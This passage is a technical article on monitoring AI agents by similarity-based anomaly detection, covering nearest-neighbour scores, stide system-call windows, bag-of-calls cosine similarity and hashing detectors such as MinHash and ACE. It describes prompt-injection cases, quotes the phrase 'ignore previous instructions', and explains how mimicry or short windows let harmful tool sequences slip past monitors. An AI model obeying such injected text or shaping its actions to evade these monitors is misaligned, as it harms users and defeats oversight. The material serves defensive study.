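# Similarity-based anomaly detection for the inputs and tool calls of AI agents

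## What is compared, and what counts as unusual

Similarity-based anomaly detection monitors software by comparing each new piece of activity with stored examples of the software's normal activity. The operator investigates anything very different from all of them. For an AI agent, the activity is the text it receives and the requests it sends to other programs. The method needs no examples of attacks and no written list of suspicious signs, but it misses harmful activity that resembles the normal examples.

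### Agents, traces and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are outside programs such as a mail client, a database or a web service. An agent that plans trips might look up the weather, then the location, then hotels, with a separate tool for each. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe an agent as a policy π that picks the next action from what has happened so far:

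a_t = π(h_t, G, T)

Here h_t is the history of earlier actions and their results, G is the goal, and T is the set of available tools. The action a_t is either a tool call or a decision to finish.

A tool call has a name and arguments, and it returns a result. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a standard for recording what software does, the agent calls get_weather with the location Paris and gets back "rainy, 57°F". A session is everything an agent does for one task, from the request to the last step, and a trace is the ordered record of the session's calls, arguments and results. Traces are fairly easy to obtain. Liu and colleagues take theirs from a gateway, which relays and logs the traffic between the agent and its tools, so they don't need the agent's prompts or internal reasoning. The recording formats are not yet final.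 OpenTelemetry marks a companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as in development. It provides an operation name for running a tool and an identifier that links the records of one conversation.

Since the history h_t contains the results of earlier calls, anyone who can write text that a tool will return can influence what the agent does next. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this deliberately by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a document for an agent to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. David C attributes the weakness to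 how language models work. A database engine can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all of it.

Prompt injection can cause an agent to do damage through any of its tools. David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely. He mainly recommends fixed limits on what the system may do, followed by monitoring. He says operators should know what normal operation looks like and log enough, including tool use, to notice when it changes. An attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack. Tools also go wrong with no attacker involved. Liu and colleagues mention a medical triage tool that might map "cough" to the psychiatry department, which would lead the agent to take an unusual series of actions, just as an injected instruction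 would.

### Known attacks and departures from normal

Security engineers watch for intrusions in two broad ways. Misuse detection looks for known attacks by matching activity against signatures, expert-written rules, or patterns that a classifier has learned from labelled examples. Anomaly detection models normal activity and reports departures from it. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) compares the two. A misuse detector needs training data in which every attack is correctly labelled, and it can recognise only the kinds of attack in that data. An anomaly detector can work without labelled attacks, but its alerts show only that something deviates far enough from normal, so a person has to find out what it is.

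Attacks written in ordinary language are hard for misuse detection to catch. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it. A trained classifier generalises further than a list of phrases, but it still learns only from the attacks in its training data. Anomaly detection avoids the problem of wording by assuming that an agent which has obeyed an injected instruction will do something it does not normally do. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim made the same assumption about stolen credit cards in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), since a thief is unlikely to spend the way the owner does. The assumption is more likely to hold when an agent's normal work is regular, so the method suits an assistant that answers customer mail all day much better than a general-purpose one whose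 sessions have little in common.

### The nearest-neighbour procedure

The simplest detector of this kind takes five steps to build and run.

1. Collect sessions of normal activity. Most of them become the baseline, and the rest stay aside for step 5.
2. Choose a representation. It might be the list of tool names, the n-grams in that list (runs of n consecutive calls), or an embedding, which is a vector that a model computes so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
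3. Choose a distance, meaning a rule that turns two represented items into a number that grows as they become less alike.
4. Score each new item by its distance to the k-th nearest item in the baseline.
5. Score the held-out normal sessions in the same way, set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, such as the 99th percentile, and flag any new item that exceeds it.

The anomaly score is s(x) = d(x, b_k(x)), where b_k(x) is the k-th closest baseline item to x. The detector flags x when s(x) > θ.

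Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced the score to improve on a definition by Knorr and Ng, which called a point an outlier if no more than k other points lay within a distance d of it. The user had to find a workable d by trial and error. Ranking points by the distance to their k-th neighbour removes d and also separates mild outliers from strong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues used this ranking to find the n most isolated points in a finished data set. A monitor uses a threshold instead, because it has to evaluate sessions as they arrive and on most days there may be no attack to find.

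All of this assumes that normal data form groups and anomalies lie far from them, as *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018) states. The same paper cites a large comparison in which no classical method was comprehensively better than nearest neighbours. That is a good reason to start with nearest neighbours, although it is not evidence about agent traces. Some variants of the score average the distances to all k neighbours. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) also includes the length of the average vector from the point to its neighbours, which is small when they surround the point and large when they all lie to one side.

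The threshold θ has to be set on held-out sessions, because a session already in the baseline is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. If θ is the 99th percentile of the held-out scores, about one normal session in a hundred will exceed it, provided that future normal work resembles the held-out sample. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) sets a similar threshold by ranking. Its score is the share of normal training points whose own k-th-neighbour distance is at least as large as the new point's. These shares are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for normal points and concentrated near 0 for anomalies, so flagging everything below 0.01 also gives about one false alarm per hundred normal items.

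*Sequence-based Detection of Sleeping Cell Failures in Mobile Networks* (2015), which predates language-model agents, applied similarity-based detection to event logs from a phone network. It cut the logs into overlapping windows of 15 events and represented each window by its 2-grams. Each window's score was the sum of the distances to its 35 nearest neighbours, and the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores in the training data. None of the training data was labelled "abnormal".

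For each new item, the work of the search grows with the number of stored items times the length of their vectors, according to *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015). One way to avoid this work is to replace the search with counts of hash values.

A single threshold also works badly where normal activity is dense in one region and sparse in another. An agent that files near-identical invoices all morning and does open-ended research in the afternoon would produce both kinds of region. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues illustrate the problem in *LOF* (2000) with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and two strays, one of them just outside the tight cluster. That stray can be closer to its neighbours than points in the loose cluster are to theirs, so a distance cut-off low enough to flag the stray also flags those points. Their local outlier factor divides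 the density around each of a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself, then averages the results. Points deep inside a cluster score close to 1 whether the cluster is tight or loose. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), a high score roughly means that a point is significantly farther from its neighbours than they are from each other.

### Four sessions of a mail assistant

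This example of the procedure uses an invented mail assistant whose baseline holds one session. Real use would need far more sessions, but one is enough to do the arithmetic by hand.

| Session | Tool calls, in order | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_mail, read_mail, read_mail, draft_reply, send_mail | Nothing: this is the baseline |
| 2 | search_mail, read_mail, draft_reply, send_mail | The agent omits the second read_mail |
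| 3 | search_mail, read_mail, list_contacts, export_file, send_mail | The agent lists contacts and exports a file before sending |
| 4 | search_mail, read_mail, read_mail, draft_reply, send_mail | The message goes to a stranger |

An injected instruction to steal the address book would leave a trace like session 3. Suppose each session is represented by its list of tool names, and the distance between two lists is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Session 2 is then at distance 1 from the baseline, session 3 at distance 2 and session 4 at distance 0. With k = 1 and a threshold between 1 and 2, the detector flags only session 3.

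An unusual session can be harmless. Session 2 matches nothing in the baseline only because the agent had one message to read instead of the previous two. A harmful session can also look normal. If the message in session 4 carries private mail to the stranger, the leak involves exactly the same tool names as legitimate work. An attacker can arrange this deliberately, a tactic known as mimicry.

The edit count also penalises harmless changes in the order of calls. In an example from Liu and colleagues' paper, a clinic agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort can properly call orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. Swapping two neighbouring calls counts as two edits, as many as the export in session 3. An operator can store both orders in the baseline, or choose a representation that ignores the order of independent calls. TraceAegis is closer to the second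 option. It derives rules from normal traces instead of measuring distances to stored sessions, and checks a new trace first for its order of calls and then for its meaning.

### What people still have to choose

A nearest-neighbour detector works without hand-designed features, in the sense that nobody has to specify that exporting a file is suspicious, but people still make most of the decisions that determine what it flags.

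They decide what to record. If the recorded unit is the tool name together with the recipient, session 4 moves from distance 0 to distance 1, the same as the harmless session 2. An honest first message to a new client also moves from 0 to 1. But some failures can't be detected without arguments and results. Liu and colleagues describe a clinic agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department through a familiar order of calls. OpenTelemetry's conventions make the full message history, including arguments and results, an opt-in field, so someone has to choose to record it.

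The choice of embedding model determines which differences between texts show up in their vectors. A model that places texts of similar meaning close together may give nearly the same vector to a message addressed to a colleague and the identical message addressed to a stranger. The distance function is also a choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues allow the usual geometric distances and, for text documents, functions that do not satisfy the mathematical definition of a distance.

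*A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) warns that the method's effectiveness depends on choosing k carefully for the data at hand. With k = 1, one attack that slipped into the baseline makes every later copy of itself look normal. With k = 5, five such attacks are needed to have that effect, but a legitimate task with only three stored examples looks abnormal every time. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) describes an automatic rule that tries several values of k for each item and keeps the one that gives the highest score. Its statistical test accounts for this selection and controls the probability of a false detection.

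The threshold determines how many false alarms an operator has to review. With 10,000 normal sessions a day, a threshold at the 95th percentile produces about 500 false alarms, and one at the 99.9th produces about ten. But if the operator has only 1,000 held-out sessions, the 99.9th percentile depends on just the one or two most unusual of them.

The choice of which sessions to include in the baseline may matter most. The method needs no labelled attacks, but someone has to judge that the stored sessions are normal, which is a form of labelling. If the baseline was recorded in a quiet month, ordinary activity in the busy season will look like an attack. An attack that was already under way when the baseline was recorded will be treated as normal.

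### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Evaluations need to report both, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a classifier for agent traces with a false-positive rate of 66.7% on benign data, which would produce too many false alerts for an operator to review. That classifier learned from labelled synthetic traces and is not a similarity detector, but the false-positive rate applies to both.

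Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. It depends on both the detector and how common attacks are, and it falls steeply when attacks are rare.

Unlike these three measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can mislead about how they will perform in use. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every harmless session and the other 10% below them all, while a second detector scores every attack above 90% of harmless sessions and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless sessions would catch 90% of attacks with the first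 detector and none with the second.

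## Stide: matching sequences of system calls against a record of normal runs

Similarity-based monitoring is much older than language-model agents. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed protecting Unix computers by recording a program's normal behavior and looking for departures from it. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones without having encountered every disease. Their work led to stide (sequence time-delay embedding), which compares short sequences of a program's system calls with those recorded during normal use.

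### System calls

A Unix program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Like a tool call, a system call has a name (open, read), takes parameters and returns a result, so an ordered list of a program's system calls looks much like an agent's trace. System calls are also how a program can do damage, just as tool calls are how an agent acts on other systems.

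Forrest and colleagues monitored privileged programs, which run with the administrator's rights. An intruder who exploits a bug in one may gain control of the whole machine. These programs are also easier to model than people, because each does a narrow job that changes little over time. The group recorded the names and order of the calls but ignored the parameters, to find out how well the simplest possible record would work.

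### Storing windows of calls

The 1996 version stored pairs. For each call, it recorded which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to a fixed limit. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, stored whole windows instead, as stide does. Storing pairs is more permissive. If the normal traces contain A B X, Y B C and A Z C, then every pair in A B C is on record even though A B C never occurred.

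The window method has three steps.

1. Trace normal runs of one program, slide a window of w calls along each trace one call at a time, and store every distinct window.
2. Slide the same window along a new trace and look up each window in the store.
3. Count the windows that are missing, and flag the trace if there are too many.

Hofmeyr and colleagues illustrate this with the trace open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap (mmap maps a file into memory). With w = 3, the trace contains five windows but only four distinct ones, because "open, read, mmap" occurs twice. If the sixth call changes from read to mmap, two of the five windows (40%) in the new trace are missing from the store.

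A count of missing windows has two weaknesses. It grows with the length of the trace, and some programs run indefinitely. It also treats a window that differs from a stored one in a single call the same as a window unlike anything in the store. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore measured how far each window was from the closest stored one. They used the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. For a new window i and stored windows j,

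d_min(i) = min over j of d(i, j)

This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, applied to single windows. A trace's score is the largest d_min among its windows, divided by w to make scores comparable across window lengths. One sufficiently unusual window is therefore enough to flag a trace of any length.

Hofmeyr and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by storing the windows in trees, so confirming that a window is known takes at most w comparisons. Only unknown windows have to be compared with the whole store, and these are rare in normal operation.

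For the invented mail assistant, session 1 is the baseline. With w = 2, it gives four windows: search_mail then read_mail, read_mail then read_mail, read_mail then draft_reply, and draft_reply then send_mail.

| Session | Windows missing from the store | Largest distance to the closest stored window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one message read instead of two) | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 3 (contacts listed and exported) | 3 of 4 | 2 |
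| 4 (reply sent to a stranger) | 0 of 4 | 0 |

In session 3, the window list_contacts, export_file differs from every stored window in both positions. Session 2, which was one edit away from the baseline when whole sessions were compared, now has no mismatches, and neither would a session in which the agent read ten messages. This tolerance depends on the short window. With w = 3, session 2 contains the unseen window search_mail, read_mail, draft_reply, and half of its windows are missing from the record. Session 4 passes at any window length because the record does not include the recipient.

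### Intrusions into three Unix programs

Forrest and colleagues began with sendmail, a complicated mail delivery program. They sent 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and origin, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, these calls produced only about 1,500 distinct pairs. In a sample of 10,000 calls, almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000. This limited variety matters because the method could not identify any sequence as abnormal if normal runs produced every possible sequence.

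The 1998 stores were also small. With a window length of ten calls, there were 1,318 stored windows for sendmail, 198 for the printing program lpr and 1,017 for the file-transfer server ftpd. Sendmail used 53 different system calls, which could form more than 10^17 windows of ten. Its store took up about nine kilobytes.

Hofmeyr and colleagues then ran five successful attacks and compared each trace with the relevant store.

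| Attack | What the attacker does | Windows missing | Largest distance, as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| syslogd | Overflows a buffer in sendmail and runs new code | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| sunsendmailcp | Makes sendmail append text to a protected file | 25% | 0.6 |
| decode | Mails an encoded file that alters files on the machine | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| lprcp | Tricks lpr into overwriting another file | 9% | 0.5 |
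| ftpd | Uses a misconfigured server to run programs as administrator | 38% | 0.7 |

All five were detectable, though in the weakest decode trace only seven windows were missing from the record of normal runs, and the most unusual of them differed from its closest stored window in two of ten positions. The method also detected two failed attacks on sendmail and a forwarding loop, a fault with no attacker in which two accounts send the same message back and forth.

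The group couldn't measure false positives in these experiments. They had designed the artificial messages to cover every normal variation and put all the resulting windows in the store, so there was no unseen normal activity that could be wrongly flagged.

### False alarms from real print jobs

To measure the false-positive rate, Hofmeyr and colleagues traced lpr in everyday use. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines over two weeks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 1,234 jobs on one machine over 13 weeks at the University of New Mexico. They built a store from up to 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs, tested the other MIT jobs against it, and repeated this 100 times. They set the threshold just strict enough to catch lprcp, the only attack they had for that program. This gave about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the store to 1,400 jobs halved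 the rate.

The group calls these figures tentative. One attack is too few to estimate recall well, and a threshold chosen to catch a particular attack may be too lax to catch others. When the store held the first 700 jobs by date, the remaining 2,066 produced only six false positives. Three came from attempts to print on a machine where a required file was missing, which an administrator would want to know about. The other three came from printing through symbolic links (files that point to other files), which was rare but harmless.

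The two sites ran the same program on the same operating system, but their stores had little in common. At a window length shorter than ten, they shared 141 windows, or 40% of the New Mexico store and 29% of the MIT one. Comparing the lprcp attack with either store still revealed it, through almost identical sets of unseen windows. A store from another site might therefore catch the same attack, but it would also raise alarms about much of the local site's normal activity.

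The researchers could be sure that their record of normal runs did not include the lprcp attack, because the attack needs about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never handled more than 200 in a day. They acknowledge that attacks are much harder to keep out of the record when nobody knows what they look like.

### Comparison with more complex models

*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) tested whether statistical models do better than a crude list of windows. It used a wider set of programs and far more normal data, with 44.5 million system calls for sendmail alone. Its version of stide used exact matching instead of Hamming distance. The unseen windows in an attack tend to come close together, so stide counted how many of the last 20 windows were missing from the store and raised an alarm when the count reached a threshold.

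Stide was compared with three alternatives. The first, t-stide, also treated a stored window as suspicious if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. The second, RIPPER, learned rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones, and a window that broke a reliable rule counted as a mismatch. The third and most elaborate was a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. Training the hidden Markov model on the largest data set took about two months, while the other methods took a few hours.

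With windows of six system calls and suitable thresholds, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each reached an average detection rate of 96.9%, missing only two traces of a tampered login program. RIPPER reached 95.3%. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but no method was best on every program, and false-positive rates differed more between programs than between methods. Only t-stide was consistently worse than the others, because a few very common windows dominated some traces and made many ordinary windows look rare by comparison. An operator who treats rare tool sequences as suspicious could flag ordinary ones for the same reason.

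Warrender and colleagues concluded that choosing what to record matters more than choosing a model. Their evidence supports this for system calls, although they had few attacks per program and didn't test the differences for statistical significance. Their way of counting errors also favoured the hidden Markov model, because it judges each call once, whereas one misplaced call makes several overlapping windows look wrong.

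Stide's published false-positive rates are per window or per call, so they look lower than the rates an operator would experience. The group estimates that a trace often has around a thousand calls, so one false alarm per thousand windows is roughly one per trace. An agent session of 20 tool calls has only 15 windows of six calls, so at the same rate, at most about 1.5% of such sessions would raise a false alarm.

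The hidden Markov model had one advantage relevant to agents, its tolerance for new repetition counts. If the training traces contain a call made once, three times and four times in a row, the model will probably accept two in a row, while stide is likely to find unseen windows. In Warrender and colleagues' data, mismatches of this kind were always false positives. A mail assistant that reads a different number of messages each day would produce many such mismatches if the windows were long.

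### Why window length matters

Hofmeyr and colleagues found that they needed windows of at least six calls to detect the weakest decode attack. They used ten to leave a margin. Other researchers adopted six without knowing why it worked, and one group found that windows of two worked just as well on its own data.

Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, explained stide's window length of six with the idea of a minimal foreign sequence, which never occurs in the normal data although every shorter sequence inside it does. Suppose an agent regularly archives messages by calling search_mail, export_file and save_file, and shares a schedule by calling list_calendar, export_file and send_mail. An injected instruction makes it mail out private messages by calling search_mail, export_file and send_mail. Both adjacent pairs of calls occur in the normal data, so windows of two miss the theft. Windows of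 three detect it because the full sequence is new.

Tan and Maxion tested this with artificial data. They generated a million symbols, about 98% of which were repetitions of the same eight-symbol pattern, and inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into separate test streams. They ran stide with every window length from two to 15. It detected an inserted sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. Every shorter window was in the store, so no alarm threshold could help. A detector based on the probability of each symbol given the preceding ones detected all the inserted sequences even with short windows, because Tan and Maxion had built them from rare pieces.

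A repeat of the 1998 experiments on the original data showed that stide needed a window of six system calls to detect the attack in a single decode trace, and could detect every other attack with shorter windows. The number six therefore reflects one attack in one collection and is no guide to the right length for another program or for an agent.

Choosing a long window in case the next attack's minimal foreign sequence is long has drawbacks. Longer windows have more possible combinations of calls and need more normal data to cover them. In the comparison by Warrender and colleagues, stide did slightly better on average with windows of six than with windows of ten, even though the longer windows had more training data. Agent sessions can also be too short for long windows. The mail assistant's sessions have four or five calls, so none contains a window of six.

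### Counting calls without their order

Stide needs a separate store for each program. In 2002 Liao and Vemuri, in *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, avoided this by treating a process (one run of a program) as a document and its system calls as the words. They represented each process by how often it made each of 50 calls, adjusted for the length of the process and with less weight on calls that were common throughout the training data. They measured the similarity of two processes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

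sim(x, y) = Σ x_i y_i / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine is 1 when two processes make the same calls in the same proportions and 0 when they have no calls in common. The detector flags a process if it makes a call that never occurred in training. Otherwise, it averages the process's similarity to the k closest normal processes and flags it if the average is too low.

Liao and Vemuri used system-call logs from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which simulated an Air Force network. The baseline was 606 normal processes from four days without attacks. The test data were 5,285 normal processes from another attack-free day and 35 attacks from the rest of the seven-week training period. With k = 10, the detector caught ten attacks with no false alarms. It caught all 35 with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.72, but wrongly flagged 23 normal processes, a false-positive rate of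 0.44%.

These are good results for such a simple representation, but they somewhat overstate the method's performance. Liao and Vemuri compared values of k and thresholds on the same data they used to report performance, so a threshold fixed in advance might have done worse. They also counted an attack as detected if any process in any of its sessions was flagged, but counted false alarms per process. If the 23 false alarms fell in different sessions, about 5.6% of the normal day's 412 sessions would need review.

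With raw counts for the mail assistant, session 2 has a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with session 1, session 3 about 0.68 and session 4 exactly 1. Session 3 would be flagged anyway, because list_contacts and export_file are not in the baseline.

Ignoring order makes the detector tolerant of harmless rearrangements, such as the clinic agent calling orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, but it also hides harmful ones. An agent that requests approval before transferring money has the same counts as one that requests it afterwards. Windows of two calls would distinguish them. Counting also delays detection. Warrender and colleagues rejected a similar count-based method for live monitoring because the vector is incomplete until the program finishes. Stide can raise an alarm partway through a run, possibly before the harmful call.

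### From programs to agents

Forrest and colleagues based their method on two assumptions, both of which are weaker for agents. The first was that normal sequences are locally consistent. They expected this to hold for many programs because the code is fixed and makes system calls at fixed places. An agent has no such code path because the language model chooses each call after reading the request and the earlier results, so it may solve one task by several legitimate routes. Hofmeyr and colleagues noted that human users vary much more than privileged programs and suggested that modelling them might require probabilities. A general-purpose assistant resembles a user in this respect.

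The second assumption was that an attack would produce unusual calls. A buffer overflow often does, because the attacker replaces part of the running program with new code. But an agent can carry out injected instructions with the tools it uses every day, so a prompt injection may not produce any unusual calls. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password for much the same reason. Attacks are even harder to detect when the attacker deliberately imitates normal sequences of calls.

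Stide also ignores the arguments of each call, so it would miss a leak like the one in session 4. Praetor, a later system for agents, checks the arguments as well as the order of tool calls. A store of windows is specific to one version and configuration of the software, so an operator who changes an agent's model, instructions or tools may have to record normal activity again.

Before relying on stide, an operator can measure whether an agent's behavior is regular enough for it. Hofmeyr and colleagues plotted the number of distinct windows against the number of print jobs and found that growth had nearly stopped after about 1,000 jobs. An operator can plot the same curve for an agent's normal sessions. If the curve is still climbing steeply when recording ends, legitimate work will keep producing unseen windows, and many of the alarms will be false.

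## ACE: replacing the neighbour search with hash counts

An agent whose normal work keeps producing new sequences needs a large baseline. This slows down a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each new item with every stored one. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of those comparisons by giving every item a short code that similar items often share. The detector can then look up only the stored items with the same code as the new one. *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)* (Luo and Shrivastava, 2017) presents a detector, ACE, that discards the stored items and keeps only a count of how many had each code.

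### The cost of comparing everything

The trees that sped up Hofmeyr and colleagues' search help less with long vectors. In *A Survey on Locality Sensitive Hashing Algorithms and their Applications*, Jafari, Maurya and colleagues (2021) report that tree-based indexes work well below about ten dimensions, but that a plain scan of the data is often faster above that. Embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions.

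Some jobs, such as removing near-duplicates from a baseline or computing the local outlier factor, need the neighbours of every stored item, so the work grows with the square of the baseline's size. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large data sets, calculates that comparing all pairs among a million documents takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons, or five days at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

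An approximate nearest-neighbour search is usually enough to check whether the baseline contains anything similar to a new item, so a detector rarely needs the exact nearest neighbour. The approximate search returns an item at most c times as far away as the true nearest one, where c is a chosen number greater than 1. LSH is one of the most popular ways to do this.

### Hash functions that keep similar items together

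An ordinary hash function turns an item of any size into a short value, and changing a single character of the item produces an unrelated value. An LSH function instead tends to give similar items the same value. Two items collide when they have the same value.

Leskovec defines the property for a family of functions. A family H is (d1, d2, p1, p2)-sensitive if, for any items x and y and a function h picked at random from H:

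- when d(x, y) < d1, the probability that h(x) = h(y) is at least p1
- when d(x, y) > d2, the probability that h(x) = h(y) is at most p2

The family is useful only if d1 is smaller than d2 and p1 is larger than p2. The probability comes from the random choice of h, so any single function may separate two similar items or merge two very different ones, and a detector combines many functions for this reason. Jafari and colleagues point out that the functions don't depend on the data, so an operator can add sessions to the baseline without choosing new ones.

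### MinHash on the mail assistant's sessions

MinHash is an LSH family for sets. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members that two sets share divided by the number of members in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Each of the mail assistant's sessions can be represented by the set of its two-call n-grams.

| Session | Two-call n-grams | Similarity to session 1 |
|---|---|---|
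| 1 (baseline) | search_mail→read_mail, read_mail→read_mail, read_mail→draft_reply, draft_reply→send_mail | 1 |
| 2 (one message read) | search_mail→read_mail, read_mail→draft_reply, draft_reply→send_mail | 3/4 |
| 3 (contacts exported) | search_mail→read_mail, read_mail→list_contacts, list_contacts→export_file, export_file→send_mail | 1/7 |
| 4 (reply sent to a stranger) | the same four as session 1 | 1 |

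MinHash puts all possible n-grams in a random order, and the hash of a session is whichever of its n-grams comes first. Sessions 1 and 3 have seven different n-grams between them, and each of the seven is equally likely to come first. The two sessions collide exactly when the first is search_mail→read_mail, the one they share, which has probability 1/7. The same argument shows that the collision probability of any two sets equals their Jaccard similarity.

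Shuffling a long list for every hash would be slow. Leskovec describes a shortcut in which an ordinary hash function gives each n-gram a number, and the MinHash is the smallest number in the set. Each further MinHash uses a different hash function. With 100 MinHashes, session 1 would agree with session 2 on about 75, with session 3 on about 14, and with session 4, which differs only in its recipient, on all 100.

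### Combining hashes into bands

A single MinHash is a poor detector because session 3 would match the baseline one time in seven. The usual remedy is to use several hashes, divided into b bands of r hashes each. Two sessions match if they agree on every hash in at least one band.

For two sessions with similarity s, all r hashes in a given band agree with probability s^r. No band agrees completely with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of sharing at least one band is therefore

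P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

| Bands and hashes per band | Session 2 matches session 1 | Session 3 matches session 1 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 20, r = 3 | 0.99998 | 0.057 |
| b = 20, r = 5 | 0.996 | 0.0012 |

The detector keeps one lookup table per band, which lists the baseline sessions under their hash values. For a new session it makes 20 lookups, however large the baseline is, and flags the session if all 20 return no sessions. Choosing b and r replaces setting a distance threshold. With 20 bands of five, Leskovec calculates that the chance of a match rises from 0.6% at a similarity of 0.2 to 47% at 0.5 and 99.96% at 0.8.

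A larger baseline needs more hashes per band, because each additional session is another chance for an accidental match. Suppose each baseline session has a similarity of 1/7 to session 3 and matches it independently of the others. With three hashes per band, session 3 would match at least one of 100 such sessions 99.7% of the time, so the detector would almost never flag it. With five hashes per band, the chance of a match is 11% for 100 sessions, 70% for 1,000, and nearly 100% for 10,000.

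Using 100 bands of ten hashes would cut the chance at 10,000 sessions to about 0.35%. Session 2 would still have a 99.7% chance of matching session 1, but each session would need 1,000 hashes instead of 100. Only distinct sessions add to the risk, since exact copies always have the same hashes.

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in High Dimensions* (2018) gives the general form of this trade-off. With n stored items, a search can use enough hashes per band that an unrelated item matches with probability 1/n. A similar item then matches with probability n^−ρ, where

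ρ = log(1/p1) / log(1/p2)

The search therefore needs about n^ρ bands to find the similar item. With p1 = 3/4 and p2 = 1/7, as in the mail example, ρ is about 0.15, so 10,000 sessions need about four bands and a million need about eight. This is far less work than a full scan, but the advantage shrinks when even similar items rarely collide. *On the Problem of p₁⁻¹ in Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2020) shows that the standard algorithm can then lose its advantage over a full scan, and proposes a change that restores this advantage in most such cases.

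### Missed neighbours and accidental matches

Hashing introduces two kinds of error. A normal session may share no band with any of its close neighbours, which causes a false alarm. An anomalous session may share a band with an unrelated one, which hides the anomaly. Accidental matches matter less in a search for similar documents, where Leskovec describes them as "not too bad" because the search then computes the true similarity and discards them.

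A detector that has kept its baseline can correct both errors. It can compute the true distance to every session that shares a band, which removes accidental matches. If no true neighbour remains, it can run a full search before raising an alarm. When most activity is normal, the full search is rarely necessary. With both checks, hashing changes the detector's speed but not its accuracy.

The general rule above assumes the first check takes place. It allows about one accidental match per band at any baseline size, and each one adds a single comparison to a search. A detector that treats every match as proof of normality would miss most anomalies at that setting.

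### SimHash for vectors

SimHash is an LSH family for vectors, such as lists of call counts or embeddings. It draws a random vector w and records one bit, the sign of w · x. The vectors at right angles to w form a flat boundary through the origin, and two items get different bits only if this boundary passes between them. If the angle between the items is θ, that happens with probability θ/π. They therefore collide with probability

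p = 1 − θ/π

The call-count vectors for sessions 1 and 2 are about 19 degrees apart, so they agree on a bit with probability 0.89. For sessions 1 and 3, the angle is about 47 degrees and the probability is 0.74, so a single bit barely distinguishes the two pairs. If we join K independent bits into one code, the probability that two vectors agree on the whole code is the single-bit probability raised to the power K. With K = 15, the probabilities for the two pairs are 0.19 and 0.010.

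### How ACE works

ACE uses SimHash codes but stores no items and computes no distances. Luo and Shrivastava set K = 15 and L = 50 in all their experiments.

1. Draw K × L random vectors, 750 in this case, and divide them into L groups of K.
2. Create L arrays of 2^K counters, all set to zero. Each of the 50 arrays has 32,768 counters.
3. For each baseline item, compute the 15 bits from the first group of vectors, read them as a position in the first array, and add 1 to the counter there. Do the same for the other 49 arrays, then discard the item.
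4. For a new item, find its position in each array in the same way and average the 50 counts at those positions.
5. Flag the item if its average is no higher than μ − α, where μ is the average score of the baseline items and α is a margin chosen by the operator.

Unlike a nearest-neighbour distance, this score is low for unusual items. The computation needed to score an item depends on the length of its vector and on K and L, but not on the size of the baseline.

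ACE can also keep μ up to date as the baseline grows. If the counters at a new item's positions hold A_j before it is added, the new mean is

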